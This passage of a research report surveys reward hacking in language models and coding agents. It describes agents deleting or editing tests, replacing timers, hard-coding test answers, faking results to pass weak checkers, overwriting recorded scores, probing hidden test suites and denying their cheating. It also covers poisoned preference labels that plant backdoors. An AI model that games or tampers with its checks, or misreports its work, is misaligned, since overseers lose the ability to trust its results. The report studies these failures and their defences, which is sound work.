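Some newer methods train a language model directly on the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit, but the decline still appears. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

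Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the number of labels matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M labelled comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The first term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random draws lies above the average by roughly √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, so no use of the labels can gain more than that. The developer should therefore let K grow with log M, because a smaller K leaves some of the labels' information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

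Performance therefore improves slowly as labels are added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises √log M by only 40 per cent. Their data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the gold standard, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a new one.

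Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the goal plus an error, and shows that what happens to the goal as the proxy rises without limit depends on how the two are distributed. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising, even though its correlation with the proxy fades to nothing. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from error, and in one such case the goal falls to its minimum. It is hard to tell which case applies from the average error on ordinary answers, because the cases differ in their rare, extreme values.

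### Proxies that nobody can hack

More optimisation can make an imperfect proxy a worse guide to the true reward, so one might look for a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues would call such a proxy unhackable, meaning that it never ranks two policies (ways of behaving) in the opposite order to the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms. It sometimes gives a better choice the same score as a worse one, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

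The proxy that looked safe is hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the whole house with probability 0.45 and otherwise does nothing. The first averages 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. The second averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.35 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, but the owner should prefer the second.

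Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. The same holds for the set of nearly optimal policies. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist under a certain condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected that condition, which requires the policies to differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each situation.

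The theorem shows only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, and training may never come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and co-workers, 2024) offers a looser one. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts behaviour as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy does. In the worked example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers over the best of 100 is enough to show that the proxy is hackable in the strict sense. The looser threshold is reached only at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers.

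### Making work harder to evaluate

The results so far assume that the evaluator stays fixed while the agent improves. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) drop that assumption in the second part of their analysis. They borrow a model from economics in which an employee divides effort between tasks the employer can measure and tasks the employer can't.

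Suppose a program should be correct and readable, both matter equally, and the scorer checks only correctness. Let the quality of each grow as the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent that cares only about the purpose splits its effort evenly. An agent that cares equally about the score and the purpose gives readability half the weight of correctness, because readability counts only towards the purpose. It spends 80 per cent of its effort on correctness, and total quality drops from 1.41 to 1.34. Wang and Huang prove that some such loss occurs whenever the evaluator covers fewer aspects of quality than matter and the agent gives the score any weight. They call this the Goodhart regime. In this report's terms it is gaming the measurand, and checking readability as well would reduce it.

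In what Wang and Huang call the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess, so that the evaluator effectively covers fewer aspects, without touching the evaluator's code. They conjecture that a weak agent gains more by working, while a sufficiently capable one has so little left to gain from extra work that it gains more by obscuring what it does. If so, making the agent more capable could make the results worse. They have not proved this, and their argument depends on how the benefits of obscuring grow.

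In most cases this probably isn't tampering. An agent that submits a program written so that nobody can follow it, like some of those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, is exploiting instrument error, because the program is part of the submitted work and the reviewer who misreads it is unchanged. As with other human judges, it becomes tampering if the effect carries over to other work. For example, an agent that sends a reviewer so many long reports that they begin to approve everything is tampering, because it has changed how the reviewer judges.

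Wang and Huang's distinction is still useful because the cases it separates need different responses. Adding checks helps against an agent that neglects what nobody checks, but may achieve little against one that can defeat new checks faster than people can write them. Their main argument that coverage declines doesn't depend on intent either, because more capable agents produce more complex work, which is harder to evaluate even if the agents are honest.

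### Goblins in the training data

A small error in a reward signal can have wide effects. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew in later models. The company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

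If the reward model was meant to measure a playful, nerdy style, creature words were an influence quantity, because they raised the score by more than they added to the style. A single "goblin" may have justified some of the increase. The trained model exploited this measurement error without altering anything.

The habit then spread in two ways. Goblins became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting, although the reward never applied there. OpenAI also reuses answers from training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

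The evidence shows that the error reached the models, but not that it corrupted the calibration. Fine-tuning examples shape the language model, which the reward model scores, while preference labels calibrate the reward model itself. OpenAI mentions that answers reused in preference data could reinforce the habit, but it reports finding goblins only in the fine-tuning examples. Goblin answers in preference data would distort the calibration only if the labels favoured them, for example because the faulty reward model supplied the labels or because people grew used to the style. A pair in which a person marked the goblin answer as worse would help to correct the fault.

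Reuse may also have affected the starting point from which developers measure a model's drift. Developers often limit this drift, but a new model that starts with a tendency to mention goblins can keep it without drifting. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress those words.

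### Labels that are wrong

The best evidence on corrupt calibration data comes from experiments that swapped preference labels on purpose. Random swaps do little damage at first. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points while fewer than 30 per cent were wrong. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered performance by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues' rule for the value of labels also held when 33.6 per cent of them were wrong, though the fit was slightly looser.

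This tolerance makes corruption hard for quality checks to catch. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 10 per cent of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when about a sixth of the labels were swapped for one model, and about a third for another. When half of the labels were swapped, they contained no information, but the reward model still ranked answers by length rather than scoring them at random.

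How much wrong labels reduce accuracy also depends on the training method. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found sharp drops in accuracy for two common methods that learn directly from preferences, and smaller drops for methods designed to allow for wrong labels.

Reference answers can also be wrong, as in the sorting example where the agent overwrote them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and trained on the result. Llama models tended to earn high rewards but did worse on new problems, so they seem to have learned the wrong answers. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the reference answers were wrong, so a developer who saw that improvement could easily conclude that the reference answers were sound.

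Deliberately chosen errors need not cancel out the way random ones partly do. *SAFER* (2025) summarises attacks that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data, and others that manipulated a model by flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that training on a fixed set of labels still lacks defences against attacks aimed at a particular behaviour. It also cites a proof that some attacks may need a large poisoned set, so these small percentages don't apply to every attack method.

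People did the tampering in all of these experiments. The experiments show how corrupt labels affect a model, but not whether a model would corrupt its own labels.

### Test harnesses that agents rewrite

Self-improving agents have the opportunity to tamper with how their performance is measured, because they repeatedly edit their own harness, the program that manages a language model's tools, memory and tests. A loop runs each new version on a set of tasks, records the results and keeps the versions that seem best. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a harmless-looking change in which two lines overwrote the recorded accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

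The study used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness. The study also traced which findings the final best agents had inherited from earlier versions.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
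| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100.

These rates are rough. On test changes with planted edits, Luna found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless decoys. If a real change contained ten edits like the decoys, and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would wrongly flag at least one of them 48 per cent of the time. Systems that make bigger changes would get more false alarms. Wang and colleagues use "tampering" broadly, for any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, such as respecting access limits or recording which version produced a result. Only some of these edits make a reading false. Neither the rates nor the categories show whether an edit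 was meant to deceive.

The inheritance is the more worrying result, and it makes this a calibration problem too. An edit that falsifies a recorded score tampers with the measuring system. The loop then uses that score to decide which version to build on, so the false score becomes the standard for the next comparison. If a version records 1.0 whatever it does, and its descendants keep the edit, they all tie at 1.0 and selection no longer favours better ones. A shop that checks each new weight against the last one has the same weakness, because one bad weight makes all the later ones wrong even though they agree with one another.

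### Which remedy for which fault

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to know whether the reward model learned from bad labels or misjudged answers outside the range of its training data. The developer can find out by recalibrating in two separate steps. Relabelling the old pairs and retraining the reward model will lower a score that depended on corrupt labels. Labelling new pairs drawn from the trained model's current answers will also lower a score that came from errors outside that range. A developer who does both at once can't tell which problem affected the score.

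Limits on drift are meant to address instrument error by keeping a model's answers near those on which the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on drift didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model and worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early is valuable if one knows when to stop, but one can't tell that from the proxy score. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can have a very high proxy score and a low true reward while hardly drifting. Limits on drift don't fix the problem of bad labels, because a reward model trained on them is wrong near the starting point too.

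An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the scores are unreliable. Earlier work reviewed by Aouad and colleagues found that this can reduce overoptimisation. The method works only where the models' errors differ. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest gave the same verdict 89 per cent of the time, yet no model was right more than about 74 per cent of the time, so the two evidently shared many mistakes. Models trained on the same corrupt labels would probably share even more.

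Fresh human labels attack instrument error most directly, because they extend the calibration to the answers the model now gives. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might be worth. If a developer covers the same total drift d in k rounds, and retrains the reward model on new labels before each, their formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra

βd log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that drift adds up across rounds, and it can't hold for very many rounds. Nor does it reduce the loss from random noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) goes further and proves that, with its own repair method, optimising the repaired reward does no worse than a reference policy. Fresh labels fail if the judges make the same mistakes as before, or if the agent has changed what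 the judges want.

When calibration is corrupt, developers need provenance, a record of where each label and training example came from. With this record, OpenAI could remove every example written under the Nerdy reward, including those with tics nobody has noticed yet, whereas a filter for creature words catches only known tics. For a self-improving agent, the record should show which version produced each score, and the agent must not be able to edit the record or the scoring code.

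A held-out standard is a set of labels or tasks that never enters the training loop. It lets a developer test the tenth version of an agent against the same standard as the first. Comparing each version only with the one before would hide an error they share. The label-swapping results suggest that overall accuracy is not a sensitive enough test, so the developer should also check the margins and suspicious features such as length.

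Independent relabelling works well against widespread errors. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 pairs relabelled by a second team will include about 20 of them. If an attacker has flipped 0.3 per cent, a sample of that size will miss all the flipped labels 55 per cent of the time, and the team would need about 1,000 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A flipped label in the sample would still be hard to recognise, because honest people often disagree. The human raters of Gehrmann's summaries agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. Checking who supplied the labels is a more practical defence against a few well-chosen flips.

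## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Few agents can rewrite the harness that manages them, but most coding agents work in the same environment as the tests that score them. Evaluators have measured how often such agents cheat, but many published rates combine proxy exploitation with tampering.

### How tests score a coding agent

A unit test is a few lines of code that run part of a program on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. A test runner executes all the tests and counts the passes. If the task is to make a program faster, the scorer also reads a clock before and after the program runs.

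The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it can run commands and read and write files. It writes code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The test files are often in a folder the agent can read, as in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark built from real bug reports on software projects. This setup is realistic, since human programmers can usually read and edit their tests too, but it gives the agent access to much of the measuring system.

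### Five tricks and the four checks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked an agent to write a compiler for the C programming language. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This special-casing is gaming the measurand, because the submission would still score 97 per cent with an untouched copy of the visible tests, fresh reference outputs or a different test runner.

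Other agents alter or delete the tests themselves. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote a developer whose coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. Rerunning the original tests exposes this. A unit test usually contains both the comparison and the expected answer, so an agent that edits a test may be tampering with the measuring system or with its calibration. The evaluator has to look at what changed to find out which.

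Replacing the timer is also tampering, but it is harder to catch. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's model o3 replaced the function that returns the time to trick the scorer. If the submitted program contains the replacement, running it in an untouched copy of the scorer gives the same false time, because the program replaces the copy's clock as well. This check works only if the program cannot change the clock while it runs.

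An agent might instead leave the clock alone and have its program do the slow calculation while loading, before the clock starts. If the specification says to time one function, the reading is correct, but the agent has gamed the measurand because users still wait just as long. If the specification says to time the whole program, the reading wrongly leaves out the loading time, and the agent has exploited an instrument error that timing from launch would reveal.

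The last trick is to produce output that a checking program wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that it checked only for three numbers in a report and for a model file. It made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. The unaltered script accepted both.

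| Trick | Where the score falls | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up the visible tests' answers | Purpose | Gaming the measurand |
| Working before the clock starts | Purpose, or another method if the specification covers the whole run | Gaming the measurand, or exploiting instrument error |
| Made-up results in the right format | Another method | Exploiting instrument error |
| Replacing the clock | Untouched copy, if the program can't reach its clock | Tampering with the measuring system |
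| Deleting failing tests | Untouched copy | Tampering with the measuring system |

### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025 METR reported that the leading models were reward hacking in its evaluations. It also tried adding requests to the prompt, with these results, which Rogero reproduces:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
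| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. In that case, the drop from 80 to 70 per cent is only two runs, and the rise to 95 is three. So the table isn't good evidence that asking for intended methods backfires, but it does show that none of these requests came close to stopping the cheating. The table also doesn't separate proxy exploitation from tampering.

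### Tests that contradict the task

Measuring cheating usually requires somebody to read what the agent did and judge it. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making honest success impossible. They had a language model change the tests in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the written task description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The prompt told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

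GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49 per cent. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues identified four ways of cheating. Editing the tests is tampering. The other three leave the tests alone and are proxy exploitation:

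- The code recognises a particular test and returns whatever it expects.
- The code counts how often the test has called it and changes its answer on the second call.
- The code returns an object that counts as equal to anything. It is as if a shopkeeper let the miller decide whether the sack weighed enough.

The mix of cheating methods differed a lot between developers. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 per cent of the time, so editing can't account for more than 58 per cent of theirs. Combining these shares with the overall cheating rates suggests that Opus 4.1 edited tests in at least about 40 per cent of these tasks, and GPT-5 in between 8 and 31 per cent. These figures are rough, because a language model sorted the cheats and the shares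 pool two agent setups. Still, two models that cheat at nearly the same rate can need quite different defences.

Not every edit made the test results false. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that Zhong and colleagues had reversed and changed it back. This broke an explicit instruction but made the test correct again. The share of test edits is therefore an upper limit on tampering in the sense used for the sorting function.

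The four checks also give an odd result when an agent special-cases a test that expects a wrong answer. The score holds on the untouched copy and falls when the evaluator corrects the expected answer, as it would if the agent had altered the reference outputs. The second check shows that the standard is wrong, but not who made it wrong.

### Shortcuts on tasks that an agent can do honestly

Impossible tasks are an unusual test of whether a model will cheat. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that could be solved honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each task also offered shortcuts like those in ordinary evaluation setups. Fixed rules flagged runs as exploits based on their records of commands and file changes. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed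 exploits.

The benchmark has six categories of exploit. They don't line up exactly with the four classes, but most of them are close to one:

| Category | What the agent does | Nearest class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage | Takes answers from files that lie near the task | Gaming the measurand, if the aim is to test ability |
| Tampering | Alters checking code, settings or protected files | Tampering |
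| Sequence manipulation | Skips earlier steps or fakes their results | Mostly exploiting instrument error |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a weak parser or a stand-in measure | Mostly exploiting instrument error |
| Special-casing | Fits the answer to visible checks | Gaming the measurand |
| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the scorer | Interference that prevents a reading instead of falsifying it |

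Sequence manipulation was the most common type of exploit, at 31 per cent. Thaman ranks leakage second in the main text, at 24 per cent, but ranks tampering second in a figure caption, at 19 per cent. In both places Thaman writes that the top two types make up more than half of exploits. Only the main text's figures add up to more than half, so tampering probably came third, with 19 per cent.

Here are the rates for six of the models. The hard variants need more honest work but offer the same shortcuts.

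| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, hard variants | Main categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% | Leakage |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | Leakage, proxy gaming |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | Sequence manipulation, proxy gaming |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, sequence manipulation |
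| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |

Tampering was a main category of exploit for only four models, all of which had high exploit rates and had been trained heavily by reinforcement learning to reason at length. For most models with exploit rates below 1 per cent, the exploits were mainly leakage.

Cheating rose on Thaman's hard variants, whereas ImpossibleBench found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. These results can both be right. Honest work can't pass the tests on an impossible task, so an easier task only makes the cheat easier to write. In Thaman's hard variants, cheating takes the same effort as before, while honest work takes about twice as many steps.

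### Hardening the environment

Thaman then made the exploits harder, first with one measure at a time and then with all four.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| File names or codes that change with every task | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files within the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Scorer outside the sandbox, strict parsing, protected files | 3.8% |
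| All four together | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved hardly changed, at 83.2 per cent before and 82.8 per cent after. If the four measures had worked independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.3 per cent, so they did slightly better together than that. (The baseline of 6.5 per cent is higher than the plain average of the 13 models' rates, 4.6 per cent, so the two sets of figures probably cover different runs.)

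The most effective single measure combines a defence against tampering with one against misread output. Thaman doesn't separate the two, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from moving the scorer and how much from stricter parsing. The figures also reflect what agents had the opportunity to do more than what they were inclined to do. An agent can't read an answer file that has been removed, but it would presumably still read one that the evaluator had overlooked.

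Zhong and colleagues' experiment with read-only tests separates the classes better. They let agents see the tests but undid any edits before scoring, which amounts to the first of the four checks. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it did not stop special-casing or the always-equal object.

### What hidden tests catch

Special-casing requires knowing the tests, so one defence is to hide them. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, the share of impossible tasks that agents passed fell to nearly zero. But the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, because they had lost useful feedback.

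A compromise is to show some tests and keep others back. Zhao and colleagues did this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is then

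gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

This gap is close to the difference M − P from the sorting example, with the hidden tests as an estimate of how well the program serves its purpose. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap reached 100 percentage points on some of the largest tasks, compared with at most 21 on tasks under 10,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

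Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, so calling all of this reward hacking goes too far. Much more often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate. The honest attempt at a sorting function had a gap for much the same reason. Hidden tests can show that a program is bad, but somebody has to read the program to find out whether the agent cheated.

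*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating by coding agents on LiveCodeBench problems. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little. This result may not carry over to larger programs. Zhong and colleagues' AI judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where some accepted an agent's excuse that it was preserving compatibility with older software.

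Hidden tests are weaker against the other classes. If the test runner accepts an object that compares equal to anything, it will also accept that object in a hidden test. A program that replaces the clock does so whether or not its author has seen the tests. The tests also have to stay hidden, and METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

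Hiding the criteria may even encourage some kinds of faking. In Thaman's longer tasks, exploit rates rose sharply when tasks reached five steps, and the fifth step is the first that the scorer checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman attributes the rise to the agent no longer being able to check its own work, which makes shortcuts more attractive. But the hidden check was added at the same point as the extra step, so we can't tell from this experiment whether secrecy or task length mattered.

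Hidden tests can also improve the choice between candidate programs. The agent that submitted the lookup table had earlier written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program dropped it because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting on the hidden tests would have kept the real compiler, but a developer who does this repeatedly makes the hidden tests a target too.

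### Stricter specifications and better instructions

If agents neglect whatever the visible tests leave out, a developer can add more tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Their explanation is that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, and don't help one that finds the work too hard. Adding tests can reduce gaming, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting them.

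Instructions can work much better than METR's table suggests. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests, on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases with the loosest prompt, which asked it to pass all the tests, and in 1 per cent with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Between the same two prompts, the rate for o3 fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

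In that experiment, the models could only submit code and had no access to the test files, so the strict prompt reduced proxy exploitation. There is less reason to expect the same effect on tampering. On SWE-bench, where the agents could edit the tests, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, fell only from 55 to 50 per cent.

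Giving agents an acceptable way to give up may be the most useful addition. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Opus 4.1's changed much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that a way out reduced the rate substantially without eliminating it, across tasks that included sales and data entry. Naming the particular exploit that was off limits had a similar effect. METR's requests in 2025 told the model not to cheat, but not what counted as cheating or what to do when stuck, which may be why they achieved so little.

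### Cheating rates up to December 2026

Cheating remained common for much of 2026. Rogero cites a METR report covering February and March in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. It mostly did this by trying to obtain the grading criteria.

In June, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating, so its cheating rate includes both tampering and proxy exploitation. METR also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave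 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five models it had tested on hacking exercises. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, writes that the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI counts searching the web for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for answers, so these totals also mix the classes. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

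In early December, the press reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The other rates here are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

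| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates can vary widely within a company. The rate for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, is much nearer to those of the Anthropic models than to that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest rates may also depend on very few runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. One cheat in five runs of a single scenario adds 0.8 percentage points to the average across 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra's whole score is 0.8.

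Gray Swan's definition is the broadest. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent did free the space, so this is gaming the measured quantity, and no scorer was involved. A model's total under this definition could fall because it tampers less, games less, or is more careful with other people's files.

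Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's models have improved. OpenAI re-created more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than cheating, and OpenAI warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations show. Test conditions may matter for the Anthropic models too, as peralice's honeypot suggested for Claude Fable 5.2.

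METR had warned in June against reading too much into such a drop. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The low December rates could reflect real improvement or better concealment, and counting detected cheats is not enough to distinguish them.

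Rogero cites an August study by the research organisation Transluce, which examined transcripts from real use of coding agents. It found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the monitoring of their work, and classed nearly 2 per cent as severe. An agent that overstates its success misleads the user even when no test suite is involved.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

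Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A report by the coding company Cursor, which Rogero cites, also found more cheating among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with larger gaps for weaker models.

The results conflict partly because the benchmarks count different things. ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that succeed, so a weak model that tries to fool a complicated test and fails scores zero and looks honest. In SpecBench, a weak model can look dishonest because it gets a large gap when it honestly tries to build a database and fails the hidden tests. Capable models therefore look worse on ImpossibleBench and better on SpecBench.

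Thaman's benchmark partly avoids both problems because it records exploits separately from success. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly the same share of its tasks, 87.9 and 88.5 per cent, but o3 used exploits in 11.8 per cent of runs and Opus 4.5 in none. Capability alone can't explain that difference. AISI likewise thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on what the model can do.

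Giving the same model more time to reason is a cleaner test, because its training stays fixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested this way exploited their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low. The effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. Every model had at least one task on which more reasoning led to less cheating.

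## Locked scorers and leaked answer keys

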